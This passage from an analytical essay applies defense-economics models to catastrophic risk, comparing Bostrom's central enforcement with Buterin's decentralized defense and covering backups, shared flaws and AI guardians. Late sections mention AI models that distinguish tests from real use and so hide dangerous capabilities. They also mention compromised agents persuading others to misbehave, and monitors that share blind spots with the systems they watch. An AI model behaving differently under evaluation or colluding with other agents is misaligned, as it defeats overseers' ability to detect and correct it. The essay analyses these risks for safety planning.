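where m is the number of targets in a network. The defender's relative strength is v_D/(v_A·E). If that is 1 or more, the defender's payoff is v_D − v_A·E, and otherwise it is zero. The table uses the same stakes of 4 and 1 as before.

| Design | Exposure | Chance that the defense holds | Defender's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
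| Five targets | 5 | 40% | 0 |
| Three targets | 3 | 63% | 1.00 |
| Five targets, each with one backup | 2.5 | 69% | 1.50 |
| Five targets, each with two backups | 1.67 | 79% | 2.33 |

The payoffs leave out the cost of building the backups. A backup helps because the attacker must send force against both targets in a pair, while the defender protects only one of them, chosen at random. If the attacker could see which one was protected, it would send almost no force against the other, and the backup would be of little use. The backup would also be of little use if the two targets shared a flaw that let one attack defeat both.

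A defender can also arrange its targets so that few of them are critical. Kovenock and Roberson describe work by Dziubiński and Goyal in which the defender designs the network before protecting it. For a range of costs, the defender does best to connect every point to a center, forming a star, and protect only the center. This leaves fewer places to guard, but the whole network then depends on the center.

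Limiting the damage from one breach turns an all-or-nothing contest into several small ones. Shipbuilders do this with bulkheads, which confine a leak to one compartment. Suppose the five fronts in Clark and Konrad's model protect five separate regions, each with a fifth of both sides' stakes. The defender then holds each region 80% of the time, whatever happens to the others. Its total payoff rises from zero to 2.56, the same as if it had only one front to defend. This assumes that the attacker's prize shrinks along with the damage, but an attacker who wants a single spectacular success may get its whole prize from one region.

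Defenses that work against several kinds of attack have a similar effect. Suppose a defender has three units of one resource and one unit of another, and faces two kinds of attack, each with one unit of force. If each resource works against only one kind of attack, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn's formula gives the defender a 37.5% chance of success. If both resources work equally well against either kind, the chance rises to 50%, because the defender can use its surplus of one resource to make up for its shortage of the other. By the same logic, a drug that works against a family of viruses may be worth more than several stronger drugs that each work against one.

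Attackers can have weak links of their own. In Chowdhury and Topolyan's main example, the defenders are firms in an illegal cartel, and the attackers are the antitrust authorities of several countries. One successful investigation of any member brings down the cartel. Chowdhury and Topolyan describe terrorist organizations in the same way, since the discovery of one plot can expose the rest. If a plan needs five people and each independently keeps it secret with probability 0.9, it stays secret 59% of the time. Investigating attackers before they strike therefore forces every participant to avoid discovery, but this helps little against someone who can do the damage alone.

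## One guardian or many defenders

Treaties, fines and matching grants are all meant to make separate defenders act as one. The argument for having a single guardian instead is that it would be simpler, take everyone's benefit into account, avoid duplicate work, and reach every gap. Whether it would do so depends on the aggregation rule and on how it became the guardian.

### What a guardian adds

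A guardian that gets the job because everyone else free-rides counts only its own benefit, unless the others give it the duty and the money to count everyone's. In the best-shot and summation tasks, such a mandate raises A's protection from 95% to 98.3% but raises the group's total payoff by less than 0.05.

A guardian can do more in the weakest-link task, where it can either make each party build higher or do the building itself.

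| Arrangement in the weakest-link task | Protection | Total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each party builds its own stretch, best equilibrium | 75% | 1.70 |
| Each party builds its own stretch, best plan for the group | 86.7% | 1.79 |
| A fills every gap but counts only its own benefit | 85% | 2.27 |
| A builds the whole ring and counts everyone's benefit | 95% | 2.40 |

Counting everyone's benefit adds 0.09 if the parties build separately. Letting A build anywhere adds 0.57 even if A is selfish, because A's costs are much lower than C's. Varian shows that even the best plan gives less protection in a weakest-link task than in a summation task, because every party has to work, not only the one with the lowest costs. A guardian narrows that gap by doing the work of the higher-cost parties, which requires their permission but no power over them.

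Other arrangements can often replace the guardian. In a best-shot task, a fund for additional protection serves much the same purpose, as do matching grants or assessed shares in a summation task. In a weakest-link task, a minimum standard is enough if the parties have similar costs, and aid can cover the difference if their costs vary.

A single guardian's ability to avoid duplicate work helps mainly in a best-shot task with a known method, where a second complete defense adds nothing to the first. When the method is unknown, as in a search for a cure, extra attempts raise the chance of success. Under summation, every unit adds to the total, so there is no duplication to avoid, though a guardian can move the work to whoever can do it at the lowest cost. In a weakest-link task such as maintaining a dike, the only waste is the height that some owners build above the lowest stretch, which a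 common standard prevents.

Even with a known method, a second design may be worth having if the first could have a flaw that more effort wouldn't fix. Suppose A spends the 4.09 units that are best for the group, and any design has a 2% chance of such a flaw. If A puts everything into one design, the defense fails 3.6% of the time. If A splits the same effort between two unrelated designs, either of which is enough by itself, the defense fails 2.1% of the time. Three designs would lower this only to 2.0%. Each new design also has its own costs, so two are probably about right in this example.

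### Backups, links and shared flaws

Suppose that a single guardian fails 10% of the time, and that each of five defenders also fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the five back one another up, the defense fails only when all of them do, which happens 0.001% of the time (0.1⁵), or one ten-thousandth as often as with the guardian. If each of the five holds a different link and all the links must hold, the defense fails 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), about four times as often as with the guardian. To match the guardian, each of the five links would have to fail no more than 2.1% of the time. With 200 links, the limit would be about 0.05%.

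The figure for the backups depends heavily on their failures being independent. In a common-cause failure, several defenses fail together because they share a flaw. If each of the five backups fails 10% of the time, and a fifth of those failures come from a flaw they all share, all five fail together about 2% of the time instead of 0.001%.

| Number of backups | No shared failures | A tenth shared | A fifth shared | Half shared |
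| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

Two backups that share a tenth of their failures are slightly safer than five that share a fifth. After the second or third backup, money is usually better spent on making the designs less alike than on adding more backups.

Shared flaws weaken a set of backups, but they make a defense that needs every link less likely to fail. If every failure of the five links came from one shared flaw, the links would all fail together, and the defense would fail 10% of the time instead of 41%. If a fifth of the failures were shared, it would fail 36% of the time. A common design therefore helps links as long as one open gap does as much harm as five. If the harm grows with the number of gaps, a common design leaves the average number of gaps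 unchanged but concentrates them in fewer, more harmful events.

### A century of small risks

A defense of civilization has to hold for a long time. A guardian with a 1% chance of failing each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century without failing (0.99¹⁰⁰). For a 90% chance, its yearly risk of failure would have to be about 0.1%.

These odds improve greatly if somebody can replace a failed defender. Suppose two defenders back each other up, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in any year. If nobody replaces them, there is a 60% chance that at least one still works after a century. Five defenders would raise the chance to 90%. But if the other defender replaces a failed one within the year, disaster requires both to fail in the same year, and two defenders have a 99% chance of avoiding that for a century. Shared flaws also reduce these odds. If the two share a fifth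 of their failures, the 99% falls to 81%.

### Bostrom's case for central enforcement

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives. He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is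 false.

Bostrom's argument for central enforcement is clearest in the case of a biological discovery that would let one malicious person start a pandemic and kill billions. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In his view, every state without exception would then have to watch its people closely enough to stop all such attackers. Some states might value privacy too highly to do this, so a global institution would have to be able to compel them.

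This is a weakest-link argument, and it works if one act is enough to cause the disaster and nothing can contain the harm afterward. Bostrom's other cases don't meet both conditions. One is a bomb that almost anyone could build but that would destroy only one city. One person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, so a country with 1% of the world's population that refused to police its citizens might contain 80. If each of them destroyed a city, the result would be horrifying but might not devastate civilization by his definition, whereas a single person able to start the pandemic would be enough. Another is a more severe form of global warming, where Bostrom says it is tolerable if a few polluters slip through. Preventing it is a summation task, which has remedies besides compulsion.

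Central enforcement doesn't remove the weakest link either, because the authority still has to stop every attempt. If 8,000 people try and the authority stops each with probability 0.999, the chance that it stops all of them is about 0.03%. For a 90% chance, it could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000. If early detection, clean indoor air and vaccines formed a second layer of defense that contained 90% of the outbreaks the authority failed to prevent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 0.03% to 45%.

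Bostrom doubts that partial measures achieve much. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to commit mass destruction would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. By the same reasoning, however, a layer of defense that stops nine attacks in ten would reduce the risk by between 17% and 33%, and three independent layers of that kind would reduce it by at least half. Small improvements may be nearly useless, as he argues, but several moderate defenses in a row can provide much of the protection he wants from near-perfect policing.

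Bostrom accepts that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest took it over, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Nobody outside it could easily repair such a failure, so the annual risk of one compounds over a century. Suppose a threat has a 2% chance of destroying civilization each year. A guardian reduces this to 0.1%, but has a 1% chance each year of falling permanently into bad hands. If, for simplicity, both outcomes count as equally bad, the guardian raises the chance of a good century from 13% to 33%. If the original threat were only 0.5% a year, the same guardian would reduce the chance from 61% to 33%.

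Nobody knows either probability, and Bostrom offers no overall verdict. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance (*Vulnerable world hypothesis*, 2018). If he is right about the trend, the case for a guardian is much weaker, because the guardian could still fail. The aggregation rules also do not determine who may rightfully appoint a guardian or whether anyone could correct it.

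Part of Bostrom's case rests on timing. A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, and a surveillance system would take years to build, so he considers building one in advance and keeping it on standby. To prevent abuse, several independent parties might have to approve its use. This safeguard protects the public from the guardian, but it also makes each party a weak link. If five parties must agree and each has a 10% chance of failing to approve in time, the system stays off in 41% of emergencies.

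### Buterin's decentralized defense

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for many defenders. He wrote *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) in response to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's call for faster technological progress. In it he favors speeding up protective technologies over harmful ones, and wants these defenses to spread power rather than concentrate it. In *d/acc*, named after this program, Buterin (2025) cites Bostrom's picture of a world where everyone wears a surveillance device, and objects that a central authority is often itself the source of risk.

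His main evidence is Covid. He writes that research funded by major governments may have caused the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that coercive rules led to a political backlash. The first example is weak because the origin of the virus is still disputed. The second is a better case of common-cause failure, because health agencies that follow one authority also repeat its mistakes. But a central authority can spread good judgment too. The same organization coordinated the eradication of smallpox, which separate national programs had failed to achieve.

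In Buterin's alternative, a story set in 2042, air filters have already slowed the spread of a new virus, and cheap testers warn people when it is in the room. About 60% of people wear masks when their tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. This is enough for each patient to infect fewer than one other person on average, and the pandemic dies out.

The story turns a weakest-link task into a threshold task. If people who follow the rules neither catch nor pass on the virus, 60% compliance is enough as long as each patient would otherwise infect fewer than 2.5 others. If the rules only halve the spread among those who follow them, that limit falls to about 1.4. A careless city could still have an outbreak, but it would no longer endanger the rest. If each patient elsewhere infects 0.8 others on average, one imported case leads to about four more before the chain ends. Masks and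 filters also protect the people who pay for them, so the temptation to free-ride is smaller than in most summation tasks.

Buterin and Bostrom disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Buterin concedes that where attack is easier than defense, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent control as the protector. Bostrom also wants to speed up protective technologies, including disease monitoring and air filtration, but doubts that they are enough where attack still has the advantage after all the relevant technologies have matured. The main question is therefore whether good defenses exist against the particular threat. They plausibly do for a respiratory virus, but nobody knows of any for a nuclear bomb that a person could build at home.

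Buterin says the most compelling objection to his first essay is that strong AI might arrive within a few years, before anyone has built the defenses. If liability rules prove too weak, he would accept a central way to slow AI. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The aim would be to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. He regards this as a stopgap, since a task that takes a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

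Because the chips need all three signatures to keep running, any one body can stop them, so stopping is a best-shot task and continuing is a weakest-link task. Suppose that in an emergency each body independently has a 10% chance of signing when it should refuse. The chips would then wrongly keep running 0.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% if two signatures were enough. But requiring all three signatures causes more false alarms. If each body has a 1% chance a year of refusing by mistake, the yearly chance of a needless stop is about 3% with three required signatures and at most 0.03% with two.

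Without permission, Bostrom's surveillance system shuts down, which removes the defense, whereas Buterin's scheme shuts down the chips that pose the danger. The scheme also aims to cover only 90% to 99% of computing power, so it remains closer to a summation task and doesn't affect ordinary laptops.

### Copying one system to every gap

AI could make it much cheaper for one party to fill gaps in others' defenses. When A built on its neighbors' land, it had to repeat the work on each stretch, so raising the ring cost 0.15 per unit. An AI system has to be developed only once. If A can copy each improvement to the other two stretches for free, raising the whole ring costs 0.05 per unit, and A builds it to 3.00. Protection is 95%, the same as when A provides in a best-shot task. If copying costs 0.01 per unit on each of the other stretches, protection is 93%.

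Cheap copying thus makes a weakest-link task more like a best-shot task, with the same free-riding problem. B and C pay nothing, A stops too early, and the states or companies able to develop such a system might each wait for another to build it.

This works only where the gap is a lack of skill or effort. A copy can't get a vaccinator into homes that the Taliban have put off limits, and in Project Glasswing, AI found software flaws much faster than maintainers could release fixes. A government that suspects a rival of spying is unlikely to let the rival's AI system watch its laboratories. Bostrom's idea of revealing only what an inspector legitimately needs to know might help, since an AI inspector could examine everything and report only whether it had found a violation. The government would still have to trust the inspector's builder, perhaps by helping to build it.

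Copies also share flaws. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model financial institutions that use AI agents (systems that take actions instead of only making predictions) built on the same underlying model. The shared model creates a minimum level of risk that adding agents cannot remove, like the 2% floor for the five backups. The agents may also defer to one another, which makes them more likely to err together, and a compromised agent may persuade others to misbehave. The shared model is an attractive target because what an attacker can gain grows with the number of agents, while the effort needed to find the flaw may not.

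The paper is preliminary and theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. Its strongest claim, that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster, follows partly from an assumption that review can't intercept the irreversible action. That assumption fits an action that takes effect immediately, but many dangerous plans have several steps, and a monitor could stop some of those plans before the last step.

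A monitor catches fewer errors if it is built on the same model as the system it watches. Suppose an AI guardian makes a disastrous error 10% of the time, and a monitor misses 10% of such errors. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of cases end in disaster. If half of the guardian's errors come from a blind spot that the monitor shares, and the monitor misses 10% of the rest, the figure is 5.5%. A weaker monitor built on an unrelated model might miss 30% of the errors, but only 3% of cases would end in disaster.

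Developers may not know how large these probabilities are. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This uncertainty acts like a shared flaw. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 19%, which averages 10%. Two copies whose failures are otherwise independent both fail 1.8% of the time instead of 1%, because they have the same unknown failure rate.

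Diversity among AI systems is also a public good, and private parties will probably supply too little of it. Suppose five defenders back one another up, and all choose the best available model, which fails 10% of the time for all its users at once. If one of them switched to an unrelated model that fails 12% of the time, the chance of total failure would fall to 1.2%. But that defender would have a worse system for its everyday work, while all five would be safer. Nagaraj and Lee likewise find that separate parties underinvest in prevention when failures can spread from one to another.

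Ethereum has faced a similar problem with ordinary software. Its developers try to ensure that no single codebase controls more than half of the network, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik's latest blog post elaborates on his views regarding technological optimism* (2023). A comparable limit for AI defenders would have to apply to underlying models rather than companies, since products from ten companies may all depend on one model.

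### What the other defenders stop doing

A guardian's protection reduces what others gain from adding their own. Suppose A provides 95% protection, and the remaining 5% risk comes from a hidden flaw that more work by A can't remove. B could build an unrelated backup. The first unit of effort would cost B 0.10 and be worth 0.05 to B and 0.15 to the three parties together. B therefore builds nothing, although the group would be better off if it did.

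The same calculation suggests that defenders who already have some capacity will let it decline. They won't replace old equipment or train new experts as long as the guardian is doing well. After smallpox was eradicated, countries stopped vaccinating, and immunity faded as a new generation grew up without it. Stopping was sensible because the virus had disappeared from nature. Letting defenses lapse would be much more dangerous against a threat that a guardian is only holding back.

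This kind of loss is hard to notice because protection stays at 95% until the guardian fails. If the guardian and the backup each fail 10% of the time, both fail in 1% of cases. If the backup declines until it fails 80% of the time, both fail in 8% of cases. AI may speed up this decline, because human experts who rarely do a task themselves will probably get worse at it, and they are the ones who would have to notice that the AI system had gone wrong.

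The most powerful actors can free-ride too. Blomquist and colleagues worry that describing AI safety as everyone's responsibility could weaken the accountability of the leading developers and states, which have the most power to act. They note that a strong state may gain enough from a global public good to provide it alone, for example by setting and enforcing safety standards that serve its own interests. But if several great powers each act alone, they may provoke one another into racing and reduce the protection they provide.

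One remedy for decay is to pay others to stay ready. For example, a fund for asteroid defense might pay B to maintain a second interceptor. Another remedy is to take turns. If A and B run the defense in alternating years, average protection falls from 95% to 92.5%, but B's skills don't disappear. If B takes over only one year in five, the average is 94%. B's turns would also test whether the handover works.

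### Mixed designs

Many threats have to pass several defenses before they cause a disaster, so a group can use different structures for different parts of the task. Suppose a dangerous pathogen can escape from any of five laboratories, and each prevents an escape 90% of the time. If one fails, a response team contains the outbreak 90% of the time.

| Design | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Five separate laboratories, no response team | 41% |
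| One safety system runs all five laboratories, no response team | 10% |
| Common standard raises each laboratory to 98%, no response team | 9.6% |
| Five separate laboratories and one response team | 4.1% |
| One safety system and an independent response team | 1.0% |
| Common standard and one response team | 1.0% |
| Common standard and two teams that share a fifth of their failures | 0.25% |

The single system in the second row has no advantage over a good common standard, and both are much less safe than the combinations with a response team. The one-system design also depends more on the response team failing independently. If the team relied on the same AI model and shared half of its failures, the 1.0% would rise to 5.3%.

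The common standard is the part that most needs agreement, since it has to bind the least willing party. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety rules for aviation, nuclear power and food began nationally or regionally before they became international. They suggest that AI safety could do the same, which would use existing authorities and keep it clear who is responsible. But a weakest-link task gains little until the last party adopts the rules, which can take decades. Buterin notes that governments also tend to exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

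Reducing the number of links may be easier than strengthening all of them. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could synthesize DNA for everyone, instead of letting any laboratory buy its own machine. If each provider independently has a 1% chance of a disastrous mistake, the chance that none of them makes one is 37% with a hundred providers and 95% with five. Five providers can still compete, and one can replace another that fails.

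Liability can help maintain a minimum level of security without a central inspector. Buterin proposes holding people liable if an AI system takes over equipment they own or operate and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give owners everywhere a reason to secure their machines. Since each owner is a link, a negligence rule would work better than strict liability, as in other weakest-link tasks, though neither rule would do much against militaries.

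No party will pay enough for the backups on its own, so they need another source of funding. Buterin favors funding methods that do not put a central planner in charge. Under quadratic funding, a common pool tops up private donations so that a project with many small donors gets far more than one with a single large donor. In its basic form, a project that receives a hundred gifts of $1 ends up with $10,000, while one that receives a single gift of $100 ends up with $100. Buterin admits that this can become a popularity contest in which visible projects win and background work gets nothing. Backups are among the least visible projects, so they would probably do badly.

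He has since developed a method in which jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a given outcome, and competing AI models fill in the comparisons that the jurors didn't make. This suits software that other software visibly depends on, but it suits a spare defense less well, because jurors can't see any contribution from a backup that was never needed. It may work better to fund the backup with a fixed levy on the parties that rely on the main provider, and to make payment depend on regular drills in which the main provider stands aside.
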